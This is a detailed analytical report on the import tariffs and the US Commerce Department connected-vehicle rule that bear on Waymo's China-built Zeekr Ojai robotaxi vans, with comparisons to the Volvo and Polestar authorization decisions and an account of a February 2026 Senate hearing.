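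The $38,000 figure for the base vehicle is also uncertain. Molla used it in January as the retail price of a similar Zeekr, months before Forbes reported it as the value on import declarations. A carmaker normally charges a fleet buyer less than retail. If the customs value were $30,000, the duty would be $38,250 and the landed cost $68,250, about $18,000 less than the usual estimate.

The lowest estimate in circulation, from the investor feed Gary Black Tracker (2026) in March 2026, put an Ojai at $75,000 "delivered". It lists $40,000 for the vehicle, $24,000 for sensors and computers, and $10,000 for integration and shipping, but no tariff. Duty of 127.5% on the $40,000 vehicle would add $51,000 and bring the total to about $125,000.

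### The duty on the whole fleet

The $155 million estimate for 3,200 vans assumes that each had a customs value of $38,000 and was charged 127.5% duty, with no exemptions. About 600 of them arrived before 2026, when other rates applied. The total would be about $149 million if all 600 had been charged 102.5%, or about $160 million if they had all been charged the 147.5% that applied in the summer of 2025. The emergency duty on vans that landed in early 2026 would add a few million dollars, unless the importer gets a refund.

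An error in the customs value would change the total more. At $30,000 per van, the total for 3,200 vans falls to $122 million. The cost of Waymo's sensors and computers doesn't affect the total. If 5,100 vans arrive by the end of 2026 with a customs value of $38,000 each, the total will be about $247 million.

Waymo can spread this cost over each van's service life, but it has not published a figure for the Ojai. InsideEVs reported in January that the I-Paces had "hundreds of thousands of miles left" before retirement, so a life of 240,000 to 420,000 miles seems reasonable for a newer vehicle built as a robotaxi. The table assumes 60,000 miles a year.

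| Service life | Total miles | Duty per year | Duty per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 240,000 | $12,113 | 20 cents |
| 5 years | 300,000 | $9,690 | 16 cents |
| 7 years | 420,000 | $6,921 | 12 cents |

Morgan Stanley puts Waymo's operating cost at about $1.43 a mile with its older vehicles and $0.99 to $1.08 with the new ones, a saving of 35 to 44 cents a mile, according to figures carried by the investment platform Webull. If the bank left out the duty, as it seems to have done in its estimate of the van's price, the tariffs would cancel between a third and a half of that saving over a five-year life, or roughly half over four years.

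Spread over five years, the duty on an Ojai would be about $1.45 per ride if the vehicle provided some 6,700 paid rides a year. That annual figure is an estimate of the fleet average, based on the roughly 500,000 paid rides a week Waymo was providing in August and the fleet of about 3,900 vehicles that 快科技 reported in July.

### Why Waymo keeps importing them

Waymo is paying the duty more with investors' money than with fares. The duty on the first 3,200 vans equals more than five months of revenue, based on The Next Web's estimate of $350 million a year, but only about 1% of the $16 billion Waymo raised in February 2026. Waymo has since borrowed another $5 billion, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company will use some of that money to reach its 2027 target of 20,000 vehicles. If Waymo reached 8,000 vehicles this year and every vehicle it added in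 2027 were an Ojai, the duty on those 12,000 vans would be about $580 million.

Waymo's realistic alternative to the Ojai is the Georgia-built Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Molla prices at $35,000 and which carries no import duty. Before Waymo fits any equipment, an Ojai costs $51,450 more than an Ioniq 5. Both vehicles are meant to carry the sixth-generation Driver, so this difference stays about the same even if the estimates of Waymo's equipment costs are badly wrong. Electrek and Carscoops attribute the imports to the Ojai's lower cost compared with the I-Pace, but Waymo can't choose the I-Pace instead because Jaguar no longer makes it.

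On cost alone, then, Waymo would do better to buy the Hyundai. Newmobility.news argues that abandoning the Ojai might be even more expensive, because Waymo developed the van over several years and designed its new hardware around it. But Waymo has already spent that development money, and Axios describes the hardware as modular and transferable to other vehicles.

Avoiding a wait for Hyundai's vehicles is a better reason to pay the duty. Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, according to Stumpf, but the model was still in testing in September. Dividing $350 million of revenue by about 3,900 vehicles gives roughly $90,000 per vehicle per year, before running costs. At that rate, an Ojai would take in the extra $51,450 in about seven months of service. If Waymo would otherwise wait longer than that for a Hyundai, paying the duty could make sense, provided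 the Ojai is in service rather than parked in Mesa.

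## The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule and the base vehicle

The tariffs make each Ojai more expensive but don't limit how many Waymo can import, whereas the connected-vehicle rule can keep a vehicle out of the country entirely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote and enforces the rule, published it on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025).

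The rule restricts the parts and software that let a vehicle communicate by radio, and the software that lets it drive itself, when a company linked to China or Russia designed, made or supplied them. It does not ban a vehicle merely because a Chinese factory built it. Waymo says the van Zeekr ships has none of the restricted parts or software, so the rule should not affect it. If Waymo describes the van accurately, its reading of the rule is the better one. The Ojais that began carrying the public in 2026 probably did not depend on that reading, because the restrictions that matter most to Waymo start with model year 2027.

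### The risks BIS found

BIS concluded that Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles could let those governments collect data about Americans and control vehicles remotely. Chinese law can compel companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, to help the security services, and often forbids them to disclose the request. Companies must also report software flaws to the Chinese authorities before fixing them, which gives the authorities weaknesses to exploit. As evidence of what Chinese hackers can do, BIS cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into the networks of American infrastructure.

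A vehicle's communications unit collects and transmits information such as location, speed and voice commands. A self-driving system also records its surroundings, so a fleet could gradually build a picture of nearby power and transport sites. The same system controls the steering and brakes. BIS warned that a compromised system could open a door while the vehicle was moving, and that many vehicles failing at once could block major roads. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, spoke of cars "immediately and simultaneously disabled by somebody in Beijing", as quoted in WIRED's *Waymo Finds a Way Around US Restrictions Targeting Chinese Cars*.

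One commenter on the draft rule called these threats hypothetical. BIS agreed that many of them were "forward-looking" but said it wanted to act before anyone exploited the technology.

In March 2024 BIS considered regulating six systems, including vehicle operating systems, driver assistance and battery management. It kept only connectivity and automated driving. Industry had complained that the original list was too broad, and BIS reasoned that parts such as a battery management system usually have no radio of their own and communicate externally through the vehicle's communications unit. Waymo's arrangement depends on this choice, because an electric van from Ningbo needs software to manage its battery and could hardly have complied with a rule that covered all six systems.

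### What the rule prohibits

The rule took effect on 17 March 2025, but BIS gave its three prohibitions later starting dates.

| Prohibition | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Importing connectivity hardware with a Chinese or Russian link | Anyone importing it for vehicles, or inside a vehicle | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year |
| Importing or selling completed connected vehicles that contain covered software with such a link | Connected vehicle manufacturers | Model year 2027 |
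| Selling completed connected vehicles with any connectivity hardware or covered software, or using self-driving ones in a commercial service | Connected vehicle manufacturers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control | Model year 2027 |

A vehicle connectivity system (VCS) is hardware or software that directly enables a vehicle to send, receive or process radio communications above 450 megahertz. The definition includes cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite units, but excludes lidar, radar, cameras and receive-only equipment such as satellite navigation and broadcast radio. VCS hardware means the system's programmable components, including individual microcontrollers and chips.

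An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. The BIS rule restricts only the software in an ADS. BIS acknowledged that Chinese lidar could pose a security risk but left it for a possible later rule, so Waymo's sensors could come from China without breaching the current rule.

Covered software is software that runs on the main processors of a connectivity or automated driving system and in which someone outside the United States has an interest, such as ownership, a license or a continuing contract to update the code. BIS set no minimum share, so if a Chinese company supplied one covered component of a self-driving system, BIS would treat the whole software suite as Chinese.

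A company is linked to China if its headquarters or main place of business is there, or if a Chinese person or company can decide its important affairs through shares, board seats, contracts or other means. BIS refused to set a minimum ownership percentage because companies could rearrange their shares to stay below it. Zeekr clearly meets the definition. Its engineering center in Gothenburg does too, since Geely controls it, and designing a part in Sweden would not make that part acceptable.

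All three prohibitions apply to someone who acts "knowingly", which includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so Waymo could not protect itself by not asking what Zeekr had put in the van.

Commerce issued the rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which was also used to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. The act expressly lets the president prohibit imports and other transactions in foreign property during an emergency, so the decision does not obviously weaken a rule that bans transactions and charges no duty.

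### Whether the base vehicle is connected on arrival

BIS defines a connected vehicle as one made mainly for public roads, weighing no more than 10,000 pounds fully loaded, whose onboard hardware and software communicate wirelessly with another network or device. The Ojai is almost certainly under the weight limit. If the base vehicle has no equipment for communicating with the outside world, as Waymo says, it is not a connected vehicle when it arrives in Los Angeles.

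The definition of a connected vehicle has no minimum frequency, so a strict reader might apply it to any car with wireless tire-pressure sensors or a remote key, which many ordinary cars have. This would make little difference, because these devices commonly work below 450 megahertz, and those that do would not count as VCS hardware. BIS also excludes ultra-wideband equipment that only unlocks the vehicle. A van whose only radios are these excluded devices would contain no hardware or software that the rule restricts.

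Bluetooth is a more realistic problem because it operates well above 450 megahertz and a consumer Zeekr would normally have it for pairing a phone. A central screen would count as connectivity equipment only if it had its own radio, such as a Bluetooth or cellular module. Waymo would be safer removing a communications unit than switching it off, since a disabled modem is still a programmable part designed to communicate. Leftover parts such as brackets and fasteners are not a problem, because BIS excludes parts that do not contribute to communication.

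The van also arrives incomplete under BIS's definition. A completed connected vehicle is one that "requires no further manufacturing operations to perform its intended function", and BIS counts fitting an automated driving system as a manufacturing operation. Customs can still treat the same van as a complete passenger car, because customs classification depends on whether it has the essential character of a car. BIS considers whether the van can communicate and whether the driving system still has to be installed.

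The rule could still cover the van even if it is imported unfinished. The hardware prohibition applies to vehicle connectivity system (VCS) hardware already installed in any connected vehicle or part of one, whether or not the vehicle is finished. Any Chinese connectivity software left in the van would still be there when Waymo completed it in Arizona. Waymo's case depends much more on the missing communications equipment than on the missing driving system.

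### Waymo as the manufacturer

Waymo is the most likely "connected vehicle manufacturer" of the Ojai because it installs the Waymo Driver in Mesa. The term covers a US company that builds completed connected vehicles in the United States for sale there, imports connected vehicles for sale, or adds self-driving software to a completed connected vehicle for sale. If the base vehicle cannot communicate, Waymo fits the first description, because installing its equipment creates a connected vehicle. Waymo would fit the third description if the van were already connected. BIS said it meant to include companies that buy finished vehicles and add their own driving software.

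Some commenters had asked BIS to say that adding driving software with no Chinese or Russian origin is not manufacturing, and that a company does not come under the rule if it hires another to build vehicles for its business using the hiring company's own driving system. BIS refused both requests. It does not name the commenters, so it is unclear whether Waymo was among them, but the arrangement in the second request closely resembles the Ojai's.

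All three of the rule's descriptions of a manufacturer include the words "for sale", but Waymo keeps its vans and sells rides in them. BIS defines a sale as distributing a new completed connected vehicle for a price, whether for "purchase, lease, or other commercial operations". An operator that keeps its vehicles could argue that it does not distribute them, and therefore does not sell them under this definition.

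BIS would probably disagree. It wrote that it had included "other commercial operations" to cover robotaxi services, even without a purchase or lease. Waymo could reply that BIS then added an explicit ban on commercial services only for manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, which would have been unnecessary if running a robotaxi already counted as a sale. But BIS described that addition as a clarification. Waymo's argument would also have the odd result that an American company could run a fleet on Chinese self-driving software as long as it kept the cars. Waymo's public case relies instead on who supplies the equipment.

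### The Zeekr software that stays in the van

Recall records show that the finished Ojai still contains Zeekr's software. The code that runs the car's motor and battery appears to fall outside the definition of covered software, because it neither handles radio communications nor determines how the car should drive.

The brakes and steering are harder to classify, since the Waymo Driver cannot drive without them. The draft rule covered software that "supports" automated driving, which brake software arguably does. After industry complained, BIS changed the test to software that "directly enables" automated driving. It kept the draft's condition that the software must run on the main processor of the system concerned. A small computer that receives a braking command from Waymo and applies the brakes carries out a decision made elsewhere. BIS also lists actuators, the devices that move parts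 such as brakes and steering, among the automated-driving hardware it chose not to regulate.

Even if such code counted as part of the driving system, much of it could qualify as firmware, which BIS excludes. Firmware is software written for a particular device, mainly to control and communicate with it. BIS's example is code stored inside a controller for a vehicle's internal data network. The agency admits that firmware carries similar security risks, but says banning it would amount to banning the hardware.

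Waymo would have a problem if Zeekr supplied code that ran on Waymo's own driving computer, such as a software library that translated the Waymo Driver's decisions into commands for the van. BIS would probably call that library middleware, the layer between applications and the equipment they use, which the rule covers. BIS concedes there is no "bright line" between middleware and firmware. Where the code runs is usually a better guide than what the supplier calls it. Waymo says it develops the driving software itself, but it has not published a description of the interface between its computers and Zeekr's.

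Systems that help with steering or braking while a person drives do not meet the rule's definition of an automated driving system. If any of Zeekr's driver-assistance features remain in the van, the rule therefore does not cover their software as automated driving software.

The rule also excludes software components that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or other foreign-adversary control maintains or alters them after that date. Zeekr started production in December 2024, so much of the Ojai's original software should be old enough. But if Zeekr now changed a piece of covered software, for instance to fix a safety fault as in its 2025 recall, that piece would no longer qualify. BIS gave companies a year before the cutoff to move ownership and maintenance of their code out of Chinese control.

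Zeekr can keep updating its motor or battery software if the rule never covered it. Waymo would be safer taking over updates to any code that the rule might cover.

### Whether Geely's ownership matters

The strictest prohibition bars manufacturers under Chinese ownership or control from selling connected vehicles in the United States, even if every restricted part comes from an American supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) confirms that this includes vehicles made in American factories. The bureau reasons that a carmaker has access to all the systems in its vehicles before it sells them. These manufacturers may not run robotaxi services either.

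Waymo belongs to Alphabet, so this prohibition does not apply to it. In BIS's example of the robotaxi ban, a Chinese-controlled company buys finished cars from an American one, installs its own driving system and offers rides, which is almost the reverse of the Ojai arrangement. That company would need a specific authorization, which is permission given case by case. BIS gives no example of an American company buying a vehicle without communications equipment from a Chinese-controlled carmaker and completing it.

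Geely's ownership matters for any restricted hardware or software that Zeekr installs. In another of BIS's examples, a Chinese contract manufacturer builds cars for an American company in a third country and installs the connectivity hardware and covered software. BIS treats the Chinese manufacturer as the supplier of both, so the American company may not import the cars without permission. By the same reasoning, Zeekr could not install the Waymo Driver in Ningbo for model year 2027, even if American engineers had written all of its software. Installing the Driver in Arizona saves Waymo some duty, and from that model year it is also legally necessary.

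In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that the rule bars the sale of completed connected vehicles made by a Chinese-controlled company, "even if that manufacturing is on behalf of a U.S. connected vehicle manufacturer". Zeekr builds most of the Ojai on Waymo's behalf, so opponents of the arrangement could quote that sentence against it.

The next sentence limits the explanation's reach, because BIS reasons there that a manufacturer that integrates connectivity hardware or covered software has supplied it. If Zeekr integrates neither, the explanation does not apply, and Zeekr has not made a completed connected vehicle. The binding text does not ban Chinese bodies, batteries or motors. A regulator that wanted to stop the Ojai could more easily prove that the base vehicle contains a forbidden component than argue that the whole van counts as a forbidden component.

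The identity of the importer could also matter. According to BIS, a Chinese-controlled company may import connected vehicles containing no Chinese technology after filing a declaration, but it may not sell them. If an American subsidiary of Zeekr imports the vans and sells them to Waymo, that sale is lawful from model year 2027 only if the vans are not connected when sold. A single working modem, even one made in America, would make the sale unlawful. According to press accounts, the customs records do not name Waymo as the recipient, so such a sale is possible.

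### What Waymo told the Commerce Department

In 2024, while BIS was still drafting the rule, Waymo argued in comments to the Commerce Department that its vehicles should not be subject to the restrictions. According to WIRED's summary of the comments, Waymo's reason was that all the connected technology in the vehicles is American-owned and installed by Americans. Waymo said it receives "base vehicles" from Geely without telematics or any other means of communicating with the manufacturer, and that only "authorized personnel" install its self-driving technology, after the vehicles reach the United States.

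BIS did not adopt the term "base vehicle," which appears in neither the rule's definitions nor its exemptions. Waymo has to rely on the ordinary definitions of a connected vehicle and covered software. These support its position, but an express exemption would have been much safer.

In the week that BIS announced the final rule, Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher said the company expected to continue using Zeekr's vehicle, according to The Verge's *Waymo says its China-made, next-gen vehicle platform is still a go*. He added that Waymo had filed comments supporting the rule. Because the rule bars Chinese robotaxi operators from the American market, supporting it made commercial sense for a company that believed it could comply.

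Teicher stated Waymo's own expectation and did not cite a decision by BIS. The Commerce Department did not answer WIRED's questions about the partnership, but that is weak evidence of what BIS thought, especially in the last days of an administration.

Waymo could have asked BIS for an advisory opinion on the Ojai. BIS issues these opinions to companies about particular transactions, normally within 60 days, and a company can rely on one as long as the facts it gave were accurate and remain so. BIS does not have to publish its opinions, and it keeps its decisions on specific authorizations confidential, so it could have ruled on the Ojai privately. Without a published opinion, outsiders can judge only from the text of the rule and Waymo's description of the van.

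### The 2026 launch and model year 2027

The rule was already in force when Waymo announced public rides in May 2026, but it exempted almost any van Waymo could have been using. The software prohibition and the ban on sales by Chinese-controlled manufacturers exempt vehicles from before model year 2027, and the hardware prohibition exempts those from before model year 2030. A California collision report from January 2026 describes the Ojai involved as a 2025 model.

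Waymo removed Zeekr's modem and connectivity software, although this rule still allowed them in vans of model year 2025 or 2026. The launch therefore does not show that BIS accepted the base-vehicle argument or that Waymo found a loophole.

The next table shows how the rule would treat different vans if Waymo imported them itself and had no special permission.

| What Zeekr ships | Model year 2026 or earlier | Model years 2027 to 2029 | Model year 2030 onward |
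|---|---|---|---|
| A van with no connectivity or self-driving system, as Waymo describes it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A van with Chinese connectivity hardware but no covered Chinese software | Allowed | Hardware ban not yet in force | Prohibited |
| A van with covered Chinese connectivity or driving software | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The case in the middle row is mostly theoretical. If Zeekr installed any covered software with the hardware, it would be that software's supplier, and the van could not be sold from model year 2027. Removing the whole communications system is simpler than separating a Chinese modem from its software.

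Carmakers often start selling a new model year in the second half of the previous calendar year, so the prohibitions could have applied to some new vehicles by the autumn of 2026. BIS goes by a vehicle's designated model year, regardless of when the factory built it, as long as production under that designation lasts no more than 24 months. Zeekr could therefore lawfully keep building 2026 models for part of 2027. The import totals do not show each van's model year, but the tenth character of its vehicle identification number normally does.

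It is less clear how the software exemption applies to the vans waiting at Mesa. The exemption is for a completed vehicle "manufactured prior to model year 2027", and BIS counts Waymo's installation of the Driver as manufacturing. If Zeekr built a van as a 2026 model and Waymo finished it in 2027, BIS could in theory ask which step determines its model year. The definition of model year suggests that the van's original designation counts, which would keep it exempt. The answer matters only if the van contains software that the rule restricts.

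Ojais already in service can remain in use. *Connected Vehicles*, a summary on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, states that the rule does not apply to vehicles already on the road.

The rule's exemptions depend on the model year of the vehicle or, for hardware with no model year, on importation before 1 January 2029. None mentions the date of a contract. If Waymo had agreed in 2021 to buy vans for delivery as 2030 models, the hardware prohibition would still apply to them in full. A contract signed in 2029 would not exempt covered software in a 2027 model. Some press reports say that the rule exempts contracts made before 2030, but reporters may have confused the start of the hardware ban with a cutoff for signing agreements. BIS said it might give temporary permission to carmakers whose vehicle designs span the starting dates, but they would have to apply for it.

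The hardware ban could eventually affect Waymo's own equipment more than Zeekr's. In one of BIS's examples, an American company's import of a communications unit assembled in a third country is unlawful because the unit contains a microcontroller made in China. Waymo says it supplies the Ojai's communications equipment but has not published where the chips in that equipment were made. Installing a modem in Arizona does not change where its parts came from, so Waymo will have to know their origin before the hardware ban starts.

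### What Waymo would have to certify

Manufacturers must normally file a Declaration of Conformity with BIS at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year of a completed connected vehicle with covered software. They must give the make, model, trim and range of identification numbers, and certify that they investigated their supply chain and that no company with a Chinese or Russian link designed, developed, made or supplied the software. Importers of VCS hardware file a similar declaration. Exempt model years require neither declaration.

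A declaration is a signed statement to the government, and a knowingly false one can lead to criminal penalties. BIS first proposed a more demanding version that would have required companies to submit detailed lists of their hardware and software components. Companies now keep the evidence for ten years instead and provide it if BIS asks. They may rely on statements from their suppliers, so Waymo could base part of its declaration on assurances from Zeekr.

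Waymo may not have to file a declaration for the Ojai's software. The requirement applies only if someone outside the United States has an interest in the software, and foreign shareholders with no control over the company do not trigger it. If Waymo wrote all the covered software itself in the United States, and no foreign company licenses or maintains any of it, no software declaration is required. A base vehicle with no communications equipment would not require a hardware declaration either.

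The more completely Waymo has separated its technology from Zeekr's, the less it has to tell BIS about the van. BIS can still open an investigation, question witnesses under oath and subpoena documents, including Waymo's contracts with Zeekr. It could also inspect a base vehicle before Waymo's workers in Mesa start work on it, which would show more directly whether the van can communicate.

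## How Commerce treated Volvo and Polestar, two other Geely companies

The rule's ban on Chinese-controlled manufacturers does not cover Waymo, because Alphabet owns it, but it does cover Volvo Cars and Polestar, two Swedish carmakers that Geely controls. From model year 2027, neither may sell connected cars in the United States without a specific authorization from BIS. Volvo announced in May 2026 that it had received one, and Polestar announced in June that BIS had denied its request. BIS has not published either decision or explained why they differ.

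### How BIS decides on a specific authorization

BIS also issues general authorizations, which companies can rely on if they meet the published conditions. BIS's *General Authorizations* excludes companies under Chinese or Russian control, so Volvo and Polestar each had to apply for their own permission.

The eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online text of the rule, requires applicants to identify their ultimate owners and describe the Chinese- or Russian-linked technology and what it does. They must also assess how well they can keep those countries' governments from accessing the technology or influencing its supply, and describe their security standards and any further safeguards.

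BIS weighs the risk that someone could extract data from the car or operate it remotely, and the extent of Chinese or Russian involvement in its technology. It then considers whether the proposed safeguards would reduce those risks and could be checked by BIS or an outside assessor. The listed factors do not include American jobs or investment, but the list is not exhaustive.

BIS normally decides within 90 days but can take longer, and the company must wait for the decision before going ahead. BIS can require audits, independent assessments or lists of software components as conditions. An authorization usually lasts at least one model year or calendar year. It covers only the parties and transactions it names, and BIS can change or withdraw it at any time.

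If BIS refuses a company's application, the company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary of commerce in charge of the bureau. It can also ask BIS to reconsider at any time if it has new facts. The rule requires written reasons for a decision on an appeal, but not for the original refusal. BIS does not publish its decisions on applications, so what is known about the Volvo and Polestar cases comes from the companies, unnamed officials and the press.

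### Volvo's authorization

Volvo Cars (2026) announced on 26 May that it had permission for "the continued import and sale of connected cars" in the United States. It said the decision followed talks with American officials about its governance, technology and data security. Geely owns a majority of Volvo, and Mannes and Shepardson report in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* that Volvo confirmed it needed permission because of its ownership structure.

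Volvo did not publish any conditions. In March its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, had said Volvo's task was to show "that U.S. customer data isn't transferred to China" (quoted in TTNews' *Volvo Wins U.S. Clearance Over China-Tied Vehicle Ban*). The agreement reportedly prohibits such transfers, according to FDD's *Commerce Department to Allow Volvo Sales Despite Chinese Ownership, Espionage Concerns* (2026). FDD, a Washington research institute that is critical of the agreement, adds that neither Volvo nor the Commerce Department has given details. FDD wants the department to verify that Geely cannot reach the data or gain remote access to the cars.

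Volvo still faces limits on using Chinese software under the authorization. *Volvo Gets A Pass To Keep Importing Connected Cars To The U.S* (Dnistran) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the authorization "is not an exemption" from the rule's software requirements. This is consistent with the rule, under which an authorization lifts only the prohibitions it specifically names.

Volvo's permission probably still covers some software. BIS treats a manufacturer that builds covered software into a car as a supplier of that software, and Geely controls Volvo. The permission most likely lets Volvo act as a supplier itself but does not let it use covered software from other Chinese-controlled companies. This is an inference made without the document.

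Volvo builds the electric EX90 SUV in South Carolina and imports its other American models from Europe. Unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that the approval did not mean the administration was considering approving other Chinese-owned carmakers, TTNews reported.

### Polestar's refusal

A month later, on 25 June, Polestar (2026) announced that BIS had decided not to let it sell vehicles in the United States from model year 2027 onwards. It could still sell its existing stock and service customers' cars. Polestar gave no reason for the decision, and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment. Several weeks later, WardsAuto (2026) reported that there was still no explanation for why the two companies were treated differently.

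Geely's *Schedule 13D* (2026), a shareholding disclosure from February, lists the company's founder, Li Shufu, as the beneficial owner of 69.0% of Polestar's Class A shares, apparently including the 13.7% that Volvo Cars holds. The stakes may have changed since, because Polestar (2026) reported plans to convert about $639 million of loans from Geely's Swedish holding company and Volvo Cars into shares. Even after that conversion, Polestar would almost certainly meet the rule's test for Chinese control.

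Volvo assembles the Polestar 3 for American customers at its South Carolina plant, and the Polestar 4 sold in America comes from South Korea. Kothari's *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a letter to dealers from Peter Wexler, Polestar's US head of government affairs. Wexler wrote that the company was still trying to learn the basis for the refusal. He called Volvo's EX90, which is built on the same production line as the Polestar 3, "essentially the same" and wrote that the two cars use the same software.

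An appeal would have required the government to give its reasons in writing, but Polestar chose not to appeal. If BIS dated its refusal no later than the June announcement, the deadline to appeal was 9 August at the latest. Kothari reported on the letter on 24 August, after Polestar had given up its best chance of a written explanation.

Polestar sold only 1,861 cars in the United States in the first half of 2026, about 6% of its worldwide total. A New Jersey dealer, Prestige Imports, has sued the company, alleging that it planned its departure for two years and used Commerce's refusal as an excuse. Polestar had warned in 2024 that the rule would "effectively prohibit" its American sales, including sales of cars built there. The warning is consistent with the dealer's allegation, but a company that wanted to stay and expected to be refused could have given the same warning.

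### Possible reasons for the difference

Commerce may have treated Volvo differently from Polestar because of Volvo's South Carolina factory, though there is no public evidence of this. Volvo says it has invested more than $1.3 billion there and created over 2,000 jobs, and that its American dealers employ about 11,500 people. Refusing Volvo would have caused far more economic damage than refusing Polestar.

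Building cars in the US does little to help a Chinese-controlled manufacturer under the rule, because the ban covers its American-built cars too. Polestar was already selling a car built in the same factory that Volvo uses, and Volvo's authorization also covers cars it imports.

Polestar's point about the shared software is stronger, and Kalmowitz (2026) calls the ban a "head-scratcher" in *'Contrary To Law' Polestar Still Doesn't Understand Why It's Banned From Selling*. But two carmakers can use the same software and handle the resulting data differently, so BIS may have been satisfied with Volvo's controls and not with Polestar's. The comparison with the EX90 also leaves out the Polestar 4. Nothing public shows that either data handling or the Polestar 4 caused the refusal.

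The quality of the applications may have mattered too. Sweden's foreign trade minister, Benjamin Dousa, said he had worked closely with Volvo to make sure it met the requirements, and that Polestar had not asked for the same help. Volvo therefore seems to have had more diplomatic support, but it isn't clear from Dousa's account whether this changed the result.

### How the decisions bear on the Ojai

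Waymo's position differs from that of both carmakers, as the table shows.

| | Volvo Cars | Polestar | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Geely | Geely and its founder | Alphabet |
| Business in America | Sells cars | Sells cars | Buys base vehicles, completes them and sells rides |
| Origin of the vehicles | South Carolina and Europe | South Carolina and South Korea | Ningbo, with completion in Arizona |
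| Ban on Chinese-controlled manufacturers | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Known BIS decision | Authorization granted | Authorization refused | None |
| Published conditions | None | Not applicable | None |

Volvo and Polestar needed permission because Geely controls them. Nothing published about either decision addresses Waymo's central argument, that a van without communications equipment is not a connected vehicle when it arrives. Volvo's authorization cannot cover the Ojai, because it applies only to the parties and transactions it names. BIS refused Polestar but approved Volvo, which has the same parent, so the refusal is not a ban on everything Geely makes.

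The refusal matters more for Zeekr, which would need the same kind of permission to sell connected vans in America from model year 2027. Polestar failed to get it despite having a Swedish headquarters and a car built in South Carolina, and Zeekr has neither. Waymo would therefore take a considerable risk if it let Zeekr install the communications equipment and counted on BIS to approve the sale.

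Ford, an American company, may be a closer comparison for Waymo. Mannes and Shepardson reported in June that Ford and other carmakers were also seeking authorization to keep selling existing models. The reporters did not name the models or explain why they needed authorization. But Ford's case suggests that American ownership does not exempt a manufacturer if the technology in its cars falls under the rule.

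### Whether Waymo needs an authorization

There is no public evidence that Waymo has applied for a specific authorization, though it could have done so without outsiders knowing.

If Waymo describes the base vehicle accurately, it does not need an authorization, but BIS could still disagree. The rule lets BIS notify an individual company that it must get an authorization because its activity "could constitute a prohibited transaction". BIS could use this power to challenge the Ojai without changing the rule, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

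Waymo would need authorization if a 2027 model contained covered software from Zeekr. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule* explains that once the hardware ban starts, only the importer has to seek authorization for Chinese connectivity hardware. Waymo might not be the Ojai's importer.

According to the same law firm, BIS guidance states that the exemption for older software does not apply if a foreign company supplies the software after 17 March 2026, however old the code is. Zeekr has continued to ship vans since then, so Waymo cannot safely rely on the age of any connectivity or self-driving code that Zeekr leaves in a 2027 model.

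If Waymo had to apply, its case would be easier than Volvo's in one respect, because it has no Chinese parent to keep away from its data. It would still have to explain Zeekr's role in the restricted technology and wait for a decision before importing or selling the affected vans. At the 2026 rate of about 370 imports a month, a 90-day review could hold up roughly 1,100 Ojais.

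## The Senate dispute over security

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Waymo of "getting in bed with China" at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered that the vans from Geely arrive unable to communicate. If that is true, it deals well with fears of data collection by Zeekr and fairly well with fears of remote control. It does much less to address faults hidden in the van's parts, and it does not reduce Waymo's dependence on a Chinese factory.

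### The hearing on 4 February

The hearing was mainly about a national safety standard for self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) described a global race between American and Chinese self-driving companies and supported the connected-vehicle rule. He wrote that Waymo designs and manufactures its technology in Silicon Valley, but he did not mention Zeekr or Geely.

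A transcript of CNBC's broadcast shows that senators brought up the Chinese vans anyway (*Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026)). Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, noted that Waymo imported vehicles from China and said he was glad it was "moving away from this partnership". He asked how Congress could encourage American manufacturing and union labor. Peña replied that Waymo builds its driving system in America and installs it on a variety of vehicles. He did not correct Peters about the partnership, although imports rose sharply that year.

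Moreno first asked who would be liable if a robotaxi crashed, then whether the companies supported the connected-vehicle rule. Tesla's Lars Moravy said any policy that promotes American security and manufacturing is good, and that over 95% of Tesla's vehicles are made with North American parts. Peña said Waymo supported the rule too.

Moreno asked how that was possible when Waymo planned to bring in cars from a Chinese company. Peña began to say that Waymo uses several platforms, but Moreno interrupted to say that the current Jaguar came from Graz, Austria, and that a Geely subsidiary made its successor. Peña confirmed this, and Moreno called the arrangement "a very backdoor way of bypassing the connected vehicle rule".

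Peña answered that the Geely vehicles have "no smarts, no connectivity", and that Waymo installs its own system in America and shares no information. He added that a stable supply of vehicles helps Waymo grow faster and stay ahead of China, which Medill on the Hill (2026) also reported. Moreno said it was "completely ridiculous" to think that giving a Chinese company a market would create American jobs, then asked about fares and advertising.

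Moreno was wrong to say that Chinese-made cars could not enter the American market at the time. Neither the tariffs nor the connected-vehicle rule bans a car because of where it was built, though his bill would.

### The case against the vans

Critics of the arrangement first point out that it is hard to know what is in a modern vehicle. Miller (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described cars as controlled by "complex and opaque layers of software". A buyer can remove the modem it knows about and still miss a second radio inside another part, or a deliberate flaw in the brake software.

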